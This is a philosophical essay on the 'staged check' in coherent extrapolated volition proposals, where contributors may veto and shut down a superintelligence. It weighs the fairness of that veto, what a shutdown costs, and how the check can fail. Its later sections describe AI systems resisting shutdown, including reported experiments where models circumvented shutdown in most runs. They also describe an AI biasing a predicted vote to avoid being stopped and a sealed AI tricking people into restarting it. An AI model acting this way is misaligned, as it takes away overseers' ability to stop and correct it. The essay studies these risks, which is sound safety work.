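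The second premise is that the right comparison is with a world where the builders never made the AI. Yudkowsky wrote that one can say no until the last decision, "and humanity will be no worse off than before". Alice can reject this comparison even if a shutdown would leave the world no worse off. A labourer whose employer withholds a month's wages compares his position with what he was owed, not with where he would be if they had never met. If people earned a share in the result by letting the project proceed, the world without the AI is the wrong baseline for them.

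The third premise is that nobody is owed help in doing what the helper abhors. Yudkowsky said in 2004 that he would decline to help with certain things even if people coherently wanted* them, and that a CEV could properly decline too, though he called this "only one person's opinion". His reply to a reader supports this view. The reader had complained that an AI that fixed the world would be an outside gift, when humanity ought to solve its own problems. Yudkowsky answered that the reader could assign moral responsibility for the fix to his institute and its donors. If builders accept responsibility for what their AI does, they cannot disown the slavery by saying that the majority asked for it.

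This is the best of the three premises, because a promise to help doesn't normally bind someone to help with an atrocity. It also doesn't depend on who owns the AI, just as the case of the mad friend doesn't depend on who owns the weapons. But it excuses the builders only from running results that a decent person could abhor. And while a doctor who refuses to perform an operation for reasons of conscience can usually send the patient to a colleague, the builders may have no one else to hand the task to.

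### What it means for a contributor to end up worse off

Economists who design auctions and voting rules use a condition called a participation constraint, which requires that nobody do worse by taking part than by staying out. Write uᵢ(x) for the value of result x to contributor i, and bᵢ for the value to them of not contributing. There are two versions:

- Ex ante, before anyone knows the result: the expected value of uᵢ(x) is at least bᵢ.
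- Ex post, once the result is known: uᵢ(x) is at least bᵢ for every x that the AI might run.

The builder in the earlier example expects 85 from a project without a veto and 0 from staying out, so the ex ante constraint holds. The ex post constraint fails in the one case in ten where the result is worth −50. A veto replaces the −50 with 0, so both constraints hold. On this reading, the own-power reply is a demand that the ex post constraint be met.

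*Arbitration in Anarchy* (2020) applies a similar distinction to disputes that no state can settle by force. The parties need a reason to go to an arbitrator and, later, a reason to abide by the settlement. To give them a reason to abide by it, the arbitrator has to consider how strong each side would be if fighting resumed. A settlement can therefore last because it suits the stronger side. Builders who control an AI can likewise refuse any result they dislike, but that power isn't evidence that refusing is fair.

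Stating the constraint exactly also reveals a problem. If one engineer had stayed away, the others would probably have finished the AI without her. She would then face the same slaveowners' future, worth −50, whether or not she contributed, so the constraint holds even though she hates the result. The reply works only if the constraint compares the result with what would happen if all the contributors stayed away together.

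Yet if the aim is to protect each contributor, "our" in the reply can't refer only to the group. The contributors' vote combines their judgments, so a funder who likes a proposal may outweigh a programmer who finds it monstrous. The AI would then use her work to carry it out. A constraint that held for every contributor would give each a veto, which the procedure doesn't do.

The contributors also may not be worse off. Humans have rights in the slaveowners' future, and a contributor might live there in luxury. That future scores −50 only if a contributor's moral convictions count as part of their wellbeing.

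David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that moral rules are those on which self-interested people would rationally agree. He thought that a fair bargain has to start from what people have acquired without taking advantage of each other. His "proviso" forbids people to better their own situation through interaction that worsens someone else's. You worsen someone's situation if you leave them worse off than they could have expected to be in your absence. A passer-by who lets a stranger drown has not worsened the stranger's situation in this sense, but someone who pushed him into the river has.

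By this measure, the builders do not wrong Alice by refusing, because a shutdown leaves her with no AI, which is what she would have had without them. Running the result might wrong the builders, since the majority would gain by using the builders' work to bring about something worse for them than no AI. But Gauthier modelled the bargainers as taking no interest in one another's interests, and a contributor like that would have no reason to regret the slaveowners' future. The bargain also would not protect artificial people who do not exist yet, because they would bring nothing to it.

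The proviso may also give the builders more power than Arbital proposes. If the rest of humanity had been absent and the builders had somehow still made the AI, they could have aimed it at any future they liked. If that future would have been worth +80 to them, a shared future worth +5 would leave them worse off than if they had been alone, and they could refuse that too. Arbital avoids this conclusion because its builders choose to count everyone and keep only the power to refuse a horror. They limit themselves this way because they don't want to be jerks, though the principle about their own power doesn't require it.

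Rawls offers a more modest argument for the veto. The people in his original position must consider what he calls the strains of commitment. They may not agree to something they could not bring themselves to honour if it turned out badly for them, since that would be bad faith. He uses this against utilitarianism, which might require some people to accept worse lives for the sake of larger gains to others.

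Builders who already know they would never run the slaveowners' future should not promise to run whatever CEV produces. They should promise CEV with an exception, and state the exception before anyone relies on the promise. This argument does not help builders who promise unconditionally and discover their objection later.

It also leaves open who should hold the veto. Someone in the original position does not know whether she will be a contributor. She would want somebody to be able to stop a horrific outcome, but she has little reason to pick the people who paid for the project or wrote the code. A Last Judge chosen for good character would seem better to her.

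### Is the power really theirs?

A superintelligence would depend on much that its builders did not make, including power stations, chip factories, publicly funded science and perhaps the writings of millions of strangers. But most large projects depend on strangers' work, and this doesn't usually give those strangers a vote. A baker who sold the programmers lunch has already been paid. Someone who agreed not to oppose the project in return for having their values counted has a stronger claim, because they have received only a promise.

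Robert Nozick, who defended strong property rights in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), gives two cases that fit this dispute. In the first, a medical researcher makes a new drug from chemicals anyone can get, and sells it only on his own terms. Nozick thinks this leaves nobody worse off, since others can still get the chemicals. In the second, a man owns the only water hole in a desert. Nozick thinks he may not charge whatever he likes, even if he acquired it fairly and the other holes dried up later. AI builders resemble the researcher while other people remain free to build. Once a pivotal act has stopped every other project, they are more like the owner of the water hole, and it is less clear that they may withhold their power.

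The builders have also put everyone else at risk, because a flaw in the AI could kill people who never agreed to the attempt. By Gauthier's measure, this risk leaves them worse off than if the builders had been absent. We can add a 10% chance that the project kills everyone to the earlier example, in which a member of the majority expected 82 without a veto and 72 with one. If he scores everyone's death at −700, the project is worth 0.9 × 82 − 70 = 3.8 to him without a veto and 0.9 × 72 − 70 = −5.2 with one, so with a veto he would do better to oppose it. He therefore has a real complaint about the risk. His complaint about the veto is weaker, because the veto denies him the chance to own people, and those people have a rival claim to fairness.

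One could meet these worries by counting the public as contributors, since its money and patience could earn it a share of the contributors' vote. But the more the public has contributed, the less that vote can protect anyone from the majority. In Arbital's scenario, 90% of the public wants the slaveowners' future. If that future is worth 100 to them and −50 to everyone else, including the builders, its average value to the public is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 85. It then passes once the public holds a little over 37% of the weight, since 0.37 × 85 is about equal to 0.63 × 50.

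Arbital avoids this by stipulating that the 90% neither supported the project nor permitted it. In a real case, some of the selfish majority would surely be taxpayers, investors or engineers.

### The dispute over equal weights

The critic in the Arbital discussion who attacked equal weights made a related point about participation. The comment's author has not been established. The reply mentions sections newly added to the entry, so whoever wrote the reply was probably editing the entry, and Yudkowsky is the obvious candidate.

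Arbital argues that before anyone knows the outputs, a person has no good moral argument for putting their own extrapolated volition ahead of someone else's. The critic replied that people in that position "can surely have an argument", since each could defend a different rule for weighting people.

The critic then asked what purpose equal weights serve. If the aim is to get people to cooperate instead of fighting over AI, the natural rule would give each person enough influence that they have "no incentive to defect". This is a participation constraint, but it applies to everyone, and the alternative to taking part is fighting. Equal weights could easily violate it. In a world of eight billion people, a thousand researchers, investors and regulators would together have about 0.0000125% of the influence. Many of them have far more than that today and might fight to keep it.

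The critic doubted that there was a simple answer and gave the example of someone who became dictator of the world tomorrow and wanted not to be a jerk. The dictator could divide all resources equally among the living or leave everything where it was, and people would justifiably object to either choice. Equal weights in CEV are like the equal division, and they look neutral only to someone who already thinks that present holdings don't matter.

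The person who replied doubted that the new sections would satisfy the critic. The staged check lets contributors stop a horrific outcome whatever their share of the extrapolation, but this veto is a poor substitute for the influence they would give up. An investor who might otherwise have secured a future worth +80 would have to accept one worth +5. A regulator who allowed the project may get no veto, because it is unclear whether permission counts as a contribution.

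Growth might make the dispute less important. In *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a discussion on the Alignment Forum, one participant argues that people's selfish preferences mostly concern their own lives, and that the universe has room for today's stakeholders to live in very different ways. Most conflicts of value could then be settled with everyone getting what they want. The Arbital critic granted this for people who only want happy, normal lives. But many people also care about what happens elsewhere, and satisfying these wider preferences always takes resources that someone else wants for something different. The dispute over artificial people involves these wider preferences. A larger universe would give the owners room for more slaves, which the contributors would consider worse.

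Another way to be fairer is to protect everyone instead of only the contributors. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* suggests giving each person meaningful influence over the preferences that refer to her. Under one version of the rule, the AI would ignore a preference about Steve unless that preference expresses concern for his well-being or he would approve of the AI counting it. Alice would then have the same protection as the programmers, without having to earn it. But the rule covers only people in the extrapolation base, which doesn't include artificial people, so they would still have to rely on somebody's conscience.

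### Regret over a lost privilege

The own-power reply permits a refusal when the builders would regret having built the AI, but people can regret things for bad reasons. In 1833 the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire. Slaveowners had paid taxes to the state, so it was fairly literally using their own power against them. Many no doubt regretted supporting it, but hardly anyone now thinks that fairness entitled them to block abolition.

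A funder of the AI might be in a milder version of their position. In a future of plenty for all, he would still have every comfort, but he would no longer be richer than anyone else. If he merely minds this, the contributors' threshold should screen out his objection. But if he lives for rank, he might find equality as intolerable as the programmer finds slavery, and the vote adds up how intolerable people find a future, regardless of their reasons.

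A test in the 2004 paper could help. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it would be fair for him to own the world. Other people may advise the programmers on whether to listen to Dennis, but they can't favour themselves, because Yudkowsky will delete each adviser's name before he reads the advice. The best general advice they can give is to ignore claims like Dennis's.

Contributors could test their reasons for refusing in the same way, by restating them without names. "Nobody may own another person" already names no one. "I must stay richer than everyone else" becomes "whoever is richest must stay richest", which few people would support without knowing who that was. The test would rule out most objections based on lost privilege, but not that of the Greek who thinks everyone deserves the chance of a glorious death, because he sincerely wants the same for everyone. The procedure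 currently has no such test, so although extrapolation might make some funders ashamed of their reasons, the AI would still count the votes of the rest.

### Would they give the switch to people they abhor?

Yudkowsky's thought experiment about al-Qaeda programmers is a stricter test of the veto. He tries to follow the advice he would give them, so the builders can't claim an off switch they would deny to al-Qaeda.

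After setting out the right to refuse and the limit of three tries, he says he would give the al-Qaeda programmers the same advice. He also thinks they would object sharply if he wrote a bill of rights into his own AI. Each side can more easily tolerate the other having the power to shut the AI down than the power to steer it, because a shutdown can't turn the future into the other side's paradise.

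A shutdown switch can destroy a future that your group would have loved. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how bad the blocked futures are. Suppose two groups abhor each other's values and are equally likely to build the AI. There is a 20% chance that Everyone-CEV is horrible for your group but fine for theirs, a 20% chance of the reverse, and a 60% chance that both groups like it. A future that your group likes is worth 60 to you, and a shutdown is worth 0. Each group would use a switch only against a future that it finds horrible.

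| Value to you of a future your group finds horrible | No switch | Your group builds, with a switch | Their group builds, with a switch | Average with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 38 | 48 | 26 | 37 |
| −200 | 8 | 48 | −4 | 22 |

If a horrible future is worth -50 to you, you would do slightly better if neither group had a switch, because you would lose more from your enemies' vetoes than you would gain from your own group's. If it is worth -200, a rule that gives the switch to whoever builds the AI is clearly better for you, even though your enemies might hold it. So the test supports a veto only for real horrors, and therefore supports the high bar that Arbital sets. It also assumes that a shutdown is harmless, which may be false.

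The terrorists' extrapolated selves would decide whether to use the switch, and they might use it less than one fears. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* points out that even the worst rulers have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty that most humans share. If their better-informed selves cared mostly about such things, they would seldom find a decent future intolerable. This argument is less reassuring about sincere fanatics than about cynical dictators. A believer who thinks unbelief leads to hell might find a future of contented atheists horrible, unless more knowledge changed his beliefs about hell.

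### Does it help to announce the veto?

Much of Alice's complaint was about broken trust. The builders could avoid breaking that trust by publishing the whole procedure, including the two votes and the shutdown, before anyone decides whether to support the project. They would then be promising that everyone counts and that the contributors may refuse a horrifying result.

If the staged check is the procedure that people accepted, the argument from fair procedures supports accepting a shutdown too. A shutdown is one of the possible results, so those who accepted the procedure have to put up with it, just as the builders would have had to put up with a merely disappointing future. Wollheim's democrat would be in the same position if the constitution had always included a presidential veto. He could think the president was wrong to use it, but he couldn't say that the veto cancelled the democratic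 result, because under that constitution no result was final until the president had decided whether to veto it.

But publishing a rule doesn't make it fair. A casino that posts a sign reserving the right to cancel winning bets is honest about a bad deal, but its customers can leave, whereas people can't opt out of living with a superintelligence. Young children and isolated tribes will not have read the announcement, and someone who did read it may have had no power to object. The builders can use the announcement to answer those who relied on their word, such as the regulator and the rival who held back, but they still have to justify the veto to everyone else. For that they need the argument that nobody has to help with an atrocity.

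Announcing the veto early also has a practical drawback. A regulator who would have allowed an AI that counts everyone's values may not allow it if its funders can switch it off. People who distrust the funders might join the project just to get a share of the veto, or start a rival project. The builders could reduce this distrust by publishing the weights and the threshold when they announce the veto.

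## What a shutdown costs and what comes after it

The builders' right to refuse is easier to defend if refusing does no harm. Yudkowsky thought in 2004 that it did none, because builders who refuse before the last decision leave humanity "no worse off than before". But in the same paper he described Earth before the project as "scheduled to vanish in a puff of tiny smiley faces", his picture of what might happen if somebody trained a superintelligence to make people smile. He thought there were plenty of careless AI projects, and that cheaper computing kept making it easier for one of them to kill everybody.

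Shutting down before acting leaves humanity no worse off than it was, but it also leaves existing problems unsolved, just as a patient still has the tumour when a surgeon cancels an operation before the first cut. How much is lost by shutting down depends on where humanity was already heading.

The claim may be false even taken literally. By the time the AI predicts the contributors' verdict, somebody will have built a superintelligence and worked out how to align it. Rivals will know that it can be done and may have learned some of the methods. Other careful projects may have closed because this one seemed to be responsibly run, and a shutdown would not reopen them.

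The claim is more plausible under Arbital's later plan, in which an earlier AI has ended the immediate danger. If that protection lasts, the builders can shut down the second AI and spend decades thinking. The 2004 plan had no earlier AI, so a shutdown could easily have been fatal.

### When a fixed threshold gives the wrong answer

Suppose the contributors value extinction at 0, a good future at 100 and a terrible one at −100. After a shutdown, they expect a good future with probability 0.3, extinction with probability 0.3 and a terrible future with probability 0.4. The shutdown is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.4 × 100 = −10. If the AI's proposal is worth −5, the contributors should let it run, but they would refuse it if they used a fixed threshold of 0.

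If the terrible future is replaced with extinction, extinction has a probability of 0.7 and the shutdown is worth 0.3 × 100 = +30. A proposal worth +10 passes the threshold, although shutting down would have been 20 points better.

| What follows a shutdown | Value of shutting down | Value of the proposal | Threshold of 0 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good 0.3, extinct 0.3, terrible 0.4 | −10 | −5 | Refuse | Run |
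| Good 0.3, extinct 0.7 | +30 | +10 | Run | Refuse |

If g is the chance of a good future and t the chance of a terrible one, shutting down is worth 100 × (g − t). A threshold of 0 gives the wrong answer only for proposals whose value falls between 0 and that number. Refusing the slaveowners' future, at −50, is fairly safe, because it would be a mistake only if a terrible future were more than 50 percentage points more likely than a good one.

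Arbital's wording seems to let contributors weigh a worse alternative but not a better one. Under that rule, they avoid the mistake in the first row but not the one in the second, which leaves a bias toward running the proposal. That bias seems reasonable, because the +30 might consist largely of the contributors' hopes for an AI they would design themselves, and they would be tempted to exaggerate it.

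There is also a case for keeping the threshold fixed and accepting some mistakes. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, lists a few things Claude must never do. For example, Claude may not undermine human oversight, even to prevent someone else's far more dangerous bioweapons attack. Anthropic accepts bad results in such rare cases because it wants Claude to be predictable and reliable. A fixed threshold has the same advantage, since nobody can persuade the contributors' extrapolated selves to accept slavery by describing an even worse alternative. But Claude is one safeguard among several, while the contributors would be making a single decision about everyone's future, with no millions of other decisions to offset a rare mistake.

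The constitution also says that Claude can always refuse without violating the prohibitions, because they only restrict what Claude does, but that refusing too much has serious downsides. Similarly, a shutdown is always available and breaks no rule, but this is no evidence that it would have good results.

Setting extinction at exactly 0 is a simplification too. Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, argues that an AI that destroys humanity might go on to create enormous suffering. It might need vast numbers of robot workers or scientists, some of which could be capable of suffering. It might also simulate the evolution of life in enough detail to include minds in pain. If the contributors value this kind of extinction at −20, the shutdown in the second row is worth 30 − 0.7 × 20 = +16, which is still better than the proposal at +10. At −30, the shutdown is worth only +9, so running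 the proposal is slightly better.

Gloor also warns about "near misses", in which careful people almost succeed. An AI that tries to create happy people but has a mistake in its idea of happiness might fill the universe with miserable ones, while an AI that understands nothing about human beings may have no reason to create any. So it isn't enough for contributors to hope that the next project will be more careful than average, because a project that gets most of the way to CEV could produce something worse than a universe full of paperclips.

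### Will anyone else stop?

Both rows of the table depend on what other developers do once the AI is off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses a design for which this can matter a great deal. The AI's main goal is to be off, and its second choice is to do useful work. It starts inside a deliberately weak enclosure with an off switch just outside. The AI does the work unless it is capable enough to get out, in which case it presses the switch before it becomes dangerous.

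Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this design would never create a dangerous AI. It needs four assumptions:

- Any AI with dangerous abilities would have a weaker predecessor that could already escape the enclosure.
- Developers test such a predecessor before they build anything stronger.
- The predecessor escapes at once and presses the switch.
- The developers then stop creating stronger AIs.

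Better engineering might secure the first three assumptions, but the fourth, that developers will stop, depends on people. Developers might instead switch the AI back on inside a stronger enclosure. Conitzer worries that they would do this repeatedly, competing over who is comfortable with the biggest risk. *The Law of Stop* (2026), on the governance of AI agents, points out that no engineer can guarantee the fourth assumption.

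The staged check needs the same restraint from more people. Its builders must not restart the AI after removing the contributors' vote, and rivals must not go ahead with something worse. A builder can write the procedure into one AI, but that doesn't bind a competitor who never agreed to it.

A shutdown also doesn't change humanity's extrapolated values. If 90% of people would want* to own artificial people, a rival who builds ordinary CEV without the contributors' vote will bring about the slaveowners' future a few years later. Suppose the chance of this is one half, and that otherwise the future is worth 20. Shutting down is then worth 0.5 × (−50) + 0.5 × 20 = −15, which is still far better than carrying out the extrapolated values, which is worth −50.

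More generally, if the worst thing a rival might do is carry out the same extrapolated values, a refusal either prevents the horror or delays it. Refusing can make things worse only if a future even worse than the slaveowners' might follow. The contributors would then need to know whether rivals are likely to build an AI that torments humans as well as artificial people, and they can't infer that just from the existence of rivals.

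Delay has a price even when the builders do everything right afterwards. Suppose they are certain to finish a better AI, leading to a future worth 60, unless a rival's AI kills everyone first. If the chance of that is 3% a year, the value of shutting down falls quickly with the time they need:

| Years needed for the second attempt | Chance that humanity survives until then | Value of shutting down |
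|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 44 |
| 20 | 54% | 33 |
| 30 | 40% | 24 |

A shutdown is better than a mediocre future worth 40 if the builders need ten years, and worse if they need twenty. If an earlier AI had cut the yearly risk to 0.1%, thirty years of thinking would lose less than 2 of the 60 points. The choice therefore depends heavily on the builders' estimate of the yearly risk, which they would have to make before they know how hard the second attempt is.

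### What it takes to stop safely

Arbital's last step requires only that the AI "shuts down safely". Conitzer gives examples of unsafe shutdowns. The AI could blow up the world and itself, first release other powerful AIs to make sure it stays off, or postpone the shutdown while it rearranges the world so that nothing can go wrong with the plan. A safe shutdown would have to be quick, change very little, and leave no other AI at work.

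The shutdown goal needs a careful definition. If the AI's goal is only to press a switch, it may press it and keep running, perhaps to gather resources and press it again to be sure it worked. If its goal is only to be off, it may shut itself down in a destructive way. Conitzer suggests making the goal to shut down by pressing the switch.

The staged check should leave the AI with little to undo, because both votes come before it carries out anybody's extrapolated wishes. But the AI needs detailed knowledge of billions of people, and it may already have built data centres or instruments to collect it. The builders would have to decide in advance what happens to these and to the data.

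The record of the computation could be dangerous as well. Everyone-CEV is a worked-out plan for a future that most people would want*, and somebody who obtained it might try to carry it out. Deleting everything would prevent this, but it would also destroy the evidence the builders need to find out what went wrong. Conitzer describes another danger in a different setting, where people keep an AI sealed off and read its work only after shutting it down. The AI might use that work to trick them into switching it on again. An explanation that the CEV system leaves behind after a shutdown would deserve the same suspicion.

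The systems around the AI must also be able to cope without it. *The Law of Stop* argues that a mathematical design for AIs that accept shutdown is no help unless those systems are ready for the AI to stop. Conitzer imagines people relying on a powerful AI for years, perhaps for their survival, until it works out how to turn itself off. They might manage with an older, weaker AI, unless the same discovery lets that one turn itself off too. Builders could avoid this dependence by never giving the AI that runs the staged check any other job. If it were also holding off dangerous rivals while it extrapolated humanity's values, a shutdown would remove that protection when the builders had no replacement.

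Even an orderly shutdown would end a life if the AI had accidentally simulated someone so closely that the simulation became a person.

### An ending the AI wants, and a button it may not

In the staged check, the AI's task is to go through the steps, and after two refusals the last step is to shut down. Nobody has to press a button, and an AI that wants to complete the procedure has no reason to resist shutting down.

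An off switch that humans control is different, because it interrupts whatever the AI is trying to do. Conitzer quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, since it will fail if someone turns it off on the way.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the shutdown problem as designing an AI that people can safely turn off, that neither blocks nor forces the use of the off switch, and that otherwise pursues its objectives effectively. Theorems by Soares and colleagues and by Thornley show how hard it is to meet all these requirements at once.

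Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that we can learn much about catastrophes from these difficulties. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when he asks. An AI might similarly prefer to keep running until people ask it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request is evidence that something may be about to go very wrong, and an AI that cares about what people want has a further reason to comply. Thornley's theorem assumes an AI that doesn't care whether it has tampered with its switch as long as the results are the same, so the theorem doesn't apply to an AI that minds ignoring a request.

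Experiments so far don't settle the matter. In one that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models got around the shutdown in 88% to 95% of cases. Instructing them to allow it reduced this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, or why the shutdown was happening. Thorstad notes that nothing harmful was at stake in the original test. A model solving maths problems is also in a very different situation from a superintelligence that has to give up the future of humanity.

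A shutdown written into the AI's goal avoids the conflict only if the builders write the goal correctly. If the AI actually aims to give humanity what it wants* and treats the contributors' vote as an obstacle, it has a reason to bias its prediction of the vote toward yes, just as the coffee machine has a reason to protect its power supply. An AI that aims to carry out the procedure faithfully has no such reason, because a no satisfies its goal as well as a yes.

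The AI must also be free to bring about its own shutdown, because the staged check requires it to stop without being asked. Thornley's version of the problem forbids this, because an AI that looks for ways to get itself turned off is not much use. Thorstad drops the ban because it may be good for an AI to encourage a shutdown when its actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

One way to remove an AI's resistance to shutdown is to train it not to care how long it runs. Thorstad objects that this can make the AI much less useful. In a small game, an agent can collect a nearby coin, or press a button that gives it more time and then collect more coins. An agent trained to be neutral about time chooses at random between the short game and the long one, however many coins the long game offers. Such neutrality would suit the staged check poorly, because there the AI should continue after a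 yes and stop after two refusals.

The builders would still need an outside switch. The built-in shutdown helps when the AI has the right goal but the result is horrible. An AI with the wrong goal, such as making paperclips, has no final step that shuts it down. An AI can also have the right procedure and carry it out badly. The outside switch is for these cases, in which an AI is also most likely to resist it.

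### How many times may they try again?

According to Arbital, the builders can "rethink what to do next" after a shutdown. Yudkowsky limits them to three tries, or about 1.6 bits of influence, to keep them from rethinking until they get a future they like. Sixteen tries would give them log₂ 16 = 4 bits.

What the builders gain is easier to see as a probability. Suppose one design in sixteen happens to suit them especially well, and each try is an independent draw. The chance that at least one of n tries suits them is 1 − (15/16)ⁿ, which is 18% for three tries and 64% for sixteen. But more tries also make it likelier that they find a future anyone could tolerate:

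| Chance that at least one design qualifies | 3 tries | 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Suits the builders especially well (1 design in 16) | 18% | 64% |
| Tolerable, if half of all designs are | 88% | Almost 100% |
| Tolerable, if one design in ten is | 27% | 81% |

If half of all designs are tolerable, thirteen more tries add little safety and a lot of opportunity for favouritism. If only one in ten is tolerable, a limit of three tries leaves humanity without a tolerable design nearly three times out of four.

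Yudkowsky would see repeated failure as a sign of incompetence. He thought builders whose first try fails have demanded too little of themselves and must rethink their whole strategy before trying again. But he allowed exceptions to the limit, writing that it might be better to continue "despite cries of gerrymandering" than to give up and let humanity perish. On the earlier scale, a future slanted toward the builders might be worth 40 to everyone else, and extinction is worth 0.

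The calculation assumes that each try is independent, which is clearly wrong in the case of the selfish majority. Arbital stipulates that any reasonable way of extrapolating these people's values leads to slavery. Extrapolating them again with a different method would also fail, so three tries would be no better than one. The builders would have to change whose values they extrapolate, or give the AI a more modest task.

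Restarting also creates a loophole. Each run of the staged check includes two proposals, so eight runs would put sixteen before the contributors. To keep the builders' influence small, the limit would have to apply to all the runs together. It would also have to bind anyone who took over the project, or the builders could shut it down, found a new organisation and restart the count.

### Fallbacks other than shutting down

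Yudkowsky lists substitutes that keep the method of extrapolation but change whose values are extrapolated. One is an idealised generic human. This would do little about a selfish majority, because if nine people in ten are selfish on reflection, a generic human probably is too.

Two others start with the same generic human and push it toward either altruism or "transpersonal philosophy", roughly a concern with more than one's individual self. A strong enough push toward altruism should rule out slavery. But the builders would choose the direction and strength of the push, and a very strong one might produce someone unlike any actual human.

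The last candidate is an imaginary civilisation of varied people from "the 99% niceness bracket". Somebody has to define niceness, and Yudkowsky objects to that elsewhere in the same paper. When a reader asked whether a rare individual might have a better vision of the future than the majority, he replied that if programmers write their own criteria of wisdom and kindness into the search for leaders, they are "taking over the world by proxy". He added that we wouldn't want the al-Qaeda programmers to do this, although it might turn out all right if they extrapolated their chosen wise men far enough.

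The objection also applies to the nice civilisation, but less strongly. The builders would turn to that civilisation only after counting everyone equally had led to something horrible, so they could not use it to avoid a fair first attempt. The filter behind Fallback-CEV requires less, since it removes only people who would ignore everybody else and doesn't depend on a general definition of niceness.

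Yudkowsky also mentioned "Applied Theology", meaning a humane AI that rules as a kind of god. He disliked the idea of humanity handing over its destiny this way, but thought it better than being dead. Such an AI might protect artificial people very well, but it would also settle the future according to somebody's idea of a humane god, which is close to what CEV was supposed to avoid.

Gloor recommends something less ambitious, research on backup goals that take over if the AI's main goal fails safety tests. A backup goal should be simpler than the main one and less likely to lead to something terrible. He sees two difficulties, finding tests that people with different values can accept and making sure the backup takes over in the right circumstances. The staged check already has a test, the contributors' vote, but many of the people without a vote would not accept it.

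Yudkowsky's "emergency first aid" would be a natural backup goal for CEV. He guessed that people might want* only limited help from CEV, enough to get civilisation out of danger while leaving humanity to do its own work. The slaveowning 90% and the horrified 10% disagree about artificial people, but presumably nearly all of them want* not to die. A shutdown avoids the slavery but also fails to act on this agreement. Instead of shutting down after two refusals, the AI could prevent extinction for a while and do nothing else.

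In the first example, shutting down was worth −10. Suppose first aid halves the chances of extinction and of a terrible future, and a good future becomes more likely by the same total amount. The probabilities become 0.65 for a good future, 0.15 for extinction and 0.2 for a terrible one, so first aid is worth 65 − 20 = +45. First aid would also add a fourth possible ending to the procedure, raising the contributors' influence from about 1.6 bits to 2.

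First aid requires a superintelligence to keep running, so it gives up much of the safety of turning the AI off. The AI would need exact limits on what counts as an emergency and on when to stop. It would also have to decide what to do if people began to create artificial slaves on their own. If it interfered, the contributors would get the amendment that the procedure denies them. If it did not, it would protect the slaveowners from extinction while they built the future that the contributors had refused.

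## How the check itself can fail

A shutdown helps only if something triggers it, and in the staged check the trigger is a prediction of how the contributors would vote after extrapolation. Thomas Cederborg, whose objection Yudkowsky accepted in 2023, argues in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* that builders should not count on such a trigger. He writes about a single extrapolated judge, but the contributors' vote is the same kind of design with more people.

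### Losing the switch

The simplest failure is a bug that keeps the switch from working when it should. Cederborg adds that if the builders launched the AI only because they trusted the switch, the switch helped cause the resulting disaster.

People can also remove the check. If nobody has found a flaw in the AI's goal, people may feel so sure of it that a veto seems pointless. Those who remove the check need not be the ones who worked out how to align the AI, since a careful team may solve alignment and then lose control of whether the check is kept.

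Careful builders might disable the switch too. Suppose the extrapolated judge keeps refusing, and the builders conclude, reasonably but wrongly, that the switch is faulty. A rival is about to launch an AI with a goal everyone knows is terrible, so the builders launch their own with the switch off.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the builders could overestimate the chance that the switch is stuck on "no". They start with a 10% suspicion that it is stuck, and they think each of their designs has a 30% chance of deserving a refusal. If they treat the designs as independent, one refusal raises their suspicion to 27%, two raise it to 55% and three to 80%. But if all the designs share a flaw, such as a selfish majority, a working switch that refuses the first will refuse the rest. The later refusals then add no evidence that the switch is stuck, and the builders' suspicion should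 stay at 27%.

Cederborg proposes studying the goals themselves. Builders who could see that every available goal was bad might have no good options, but they could at least try to stop the rival another way, even one with serious drawbacks.

### A judge unwilling to overrule humans

In Cederborg's main example, the switch works perfectly. The builders extrapolate a man called Steve and give the result a veto. Their method relies on an unexamined, false assumption about what sort of thing a human mind is. It still picks out something to extrapolate. The details of that thing come from Steve's neurons, but it differs from Steve in an important way. Cederborg calls the result of extrapolating it the Extrapolated Thing.

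The Thing understands everything that has happened, including that it did not start out as a human. This makes it deeply uncomfortable about vetoing anything humans have begun, which Steve himself would not be. It also dislikes the AI's goal, but its discomfort about vetoing is stronger, so it approves.

Nobody else is in a position to object. Steve would not have joined the project if he saw what was wrong with its goal, so giving him a veto would not help. The Thing knows the builders made a mistake, but it expects every method designed by ordinary humans to rest on one. The AI won't object either, because the extrapolation method is part of its goal's definition and it has no separate standard by which the method could be wrong.

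The scruple is contrived, and a different mistake might produce a judge who refuses everything, which would be safe but useless. Cederborg only needs the example to be possible, since he is arguing against confidence in the switch. Thousands of contributors would not help much, because the AI would extrapolate them all by the same method and could give them all the same scruple. A living Last Judge would not have this particular problem.

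### Judges who approve of their own extrapolation

Builders might require the judge to endorse the method that produced it. The Thing would pass this test, since it approves of whatever humans start.

The requirement also favours some strange minds. Cederborg imagines Dave, who approves of a method of extrapolation only if it produces Dave. Suppose that every reasonable way of extrapolating Steve leads to a better-informed Steve who rejects, on principle, any method that favours minds like Dave's. The requirement disqualifies all of these versions of Steve because of that objection, so Dave may end up representing Steve.

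The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same point about ethics in general in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). Someone who can brainwash you into wanting only paperclips can probably also make you regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. He therefore considers people's approval of their own values too easy to produce to be a reliable check on those values.

A worse problem arises when CEV and the judge's extrapolation rest on the same mistaken assumption. A judge who understood the mistake would refuse the AI's proposal, but would also disapprove of how the builders had extrapolated the judge. The requirement therefore excludes this judge and favours one who cannot see the flaw. Using different methods for CEV and the judge's extrapolation doesn't help if both contain the assumption. Cederborg doesn't conclude that builders should drop the requirement, because they would first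 have to study what goes wrong with judges who oppose their own extrapolation.

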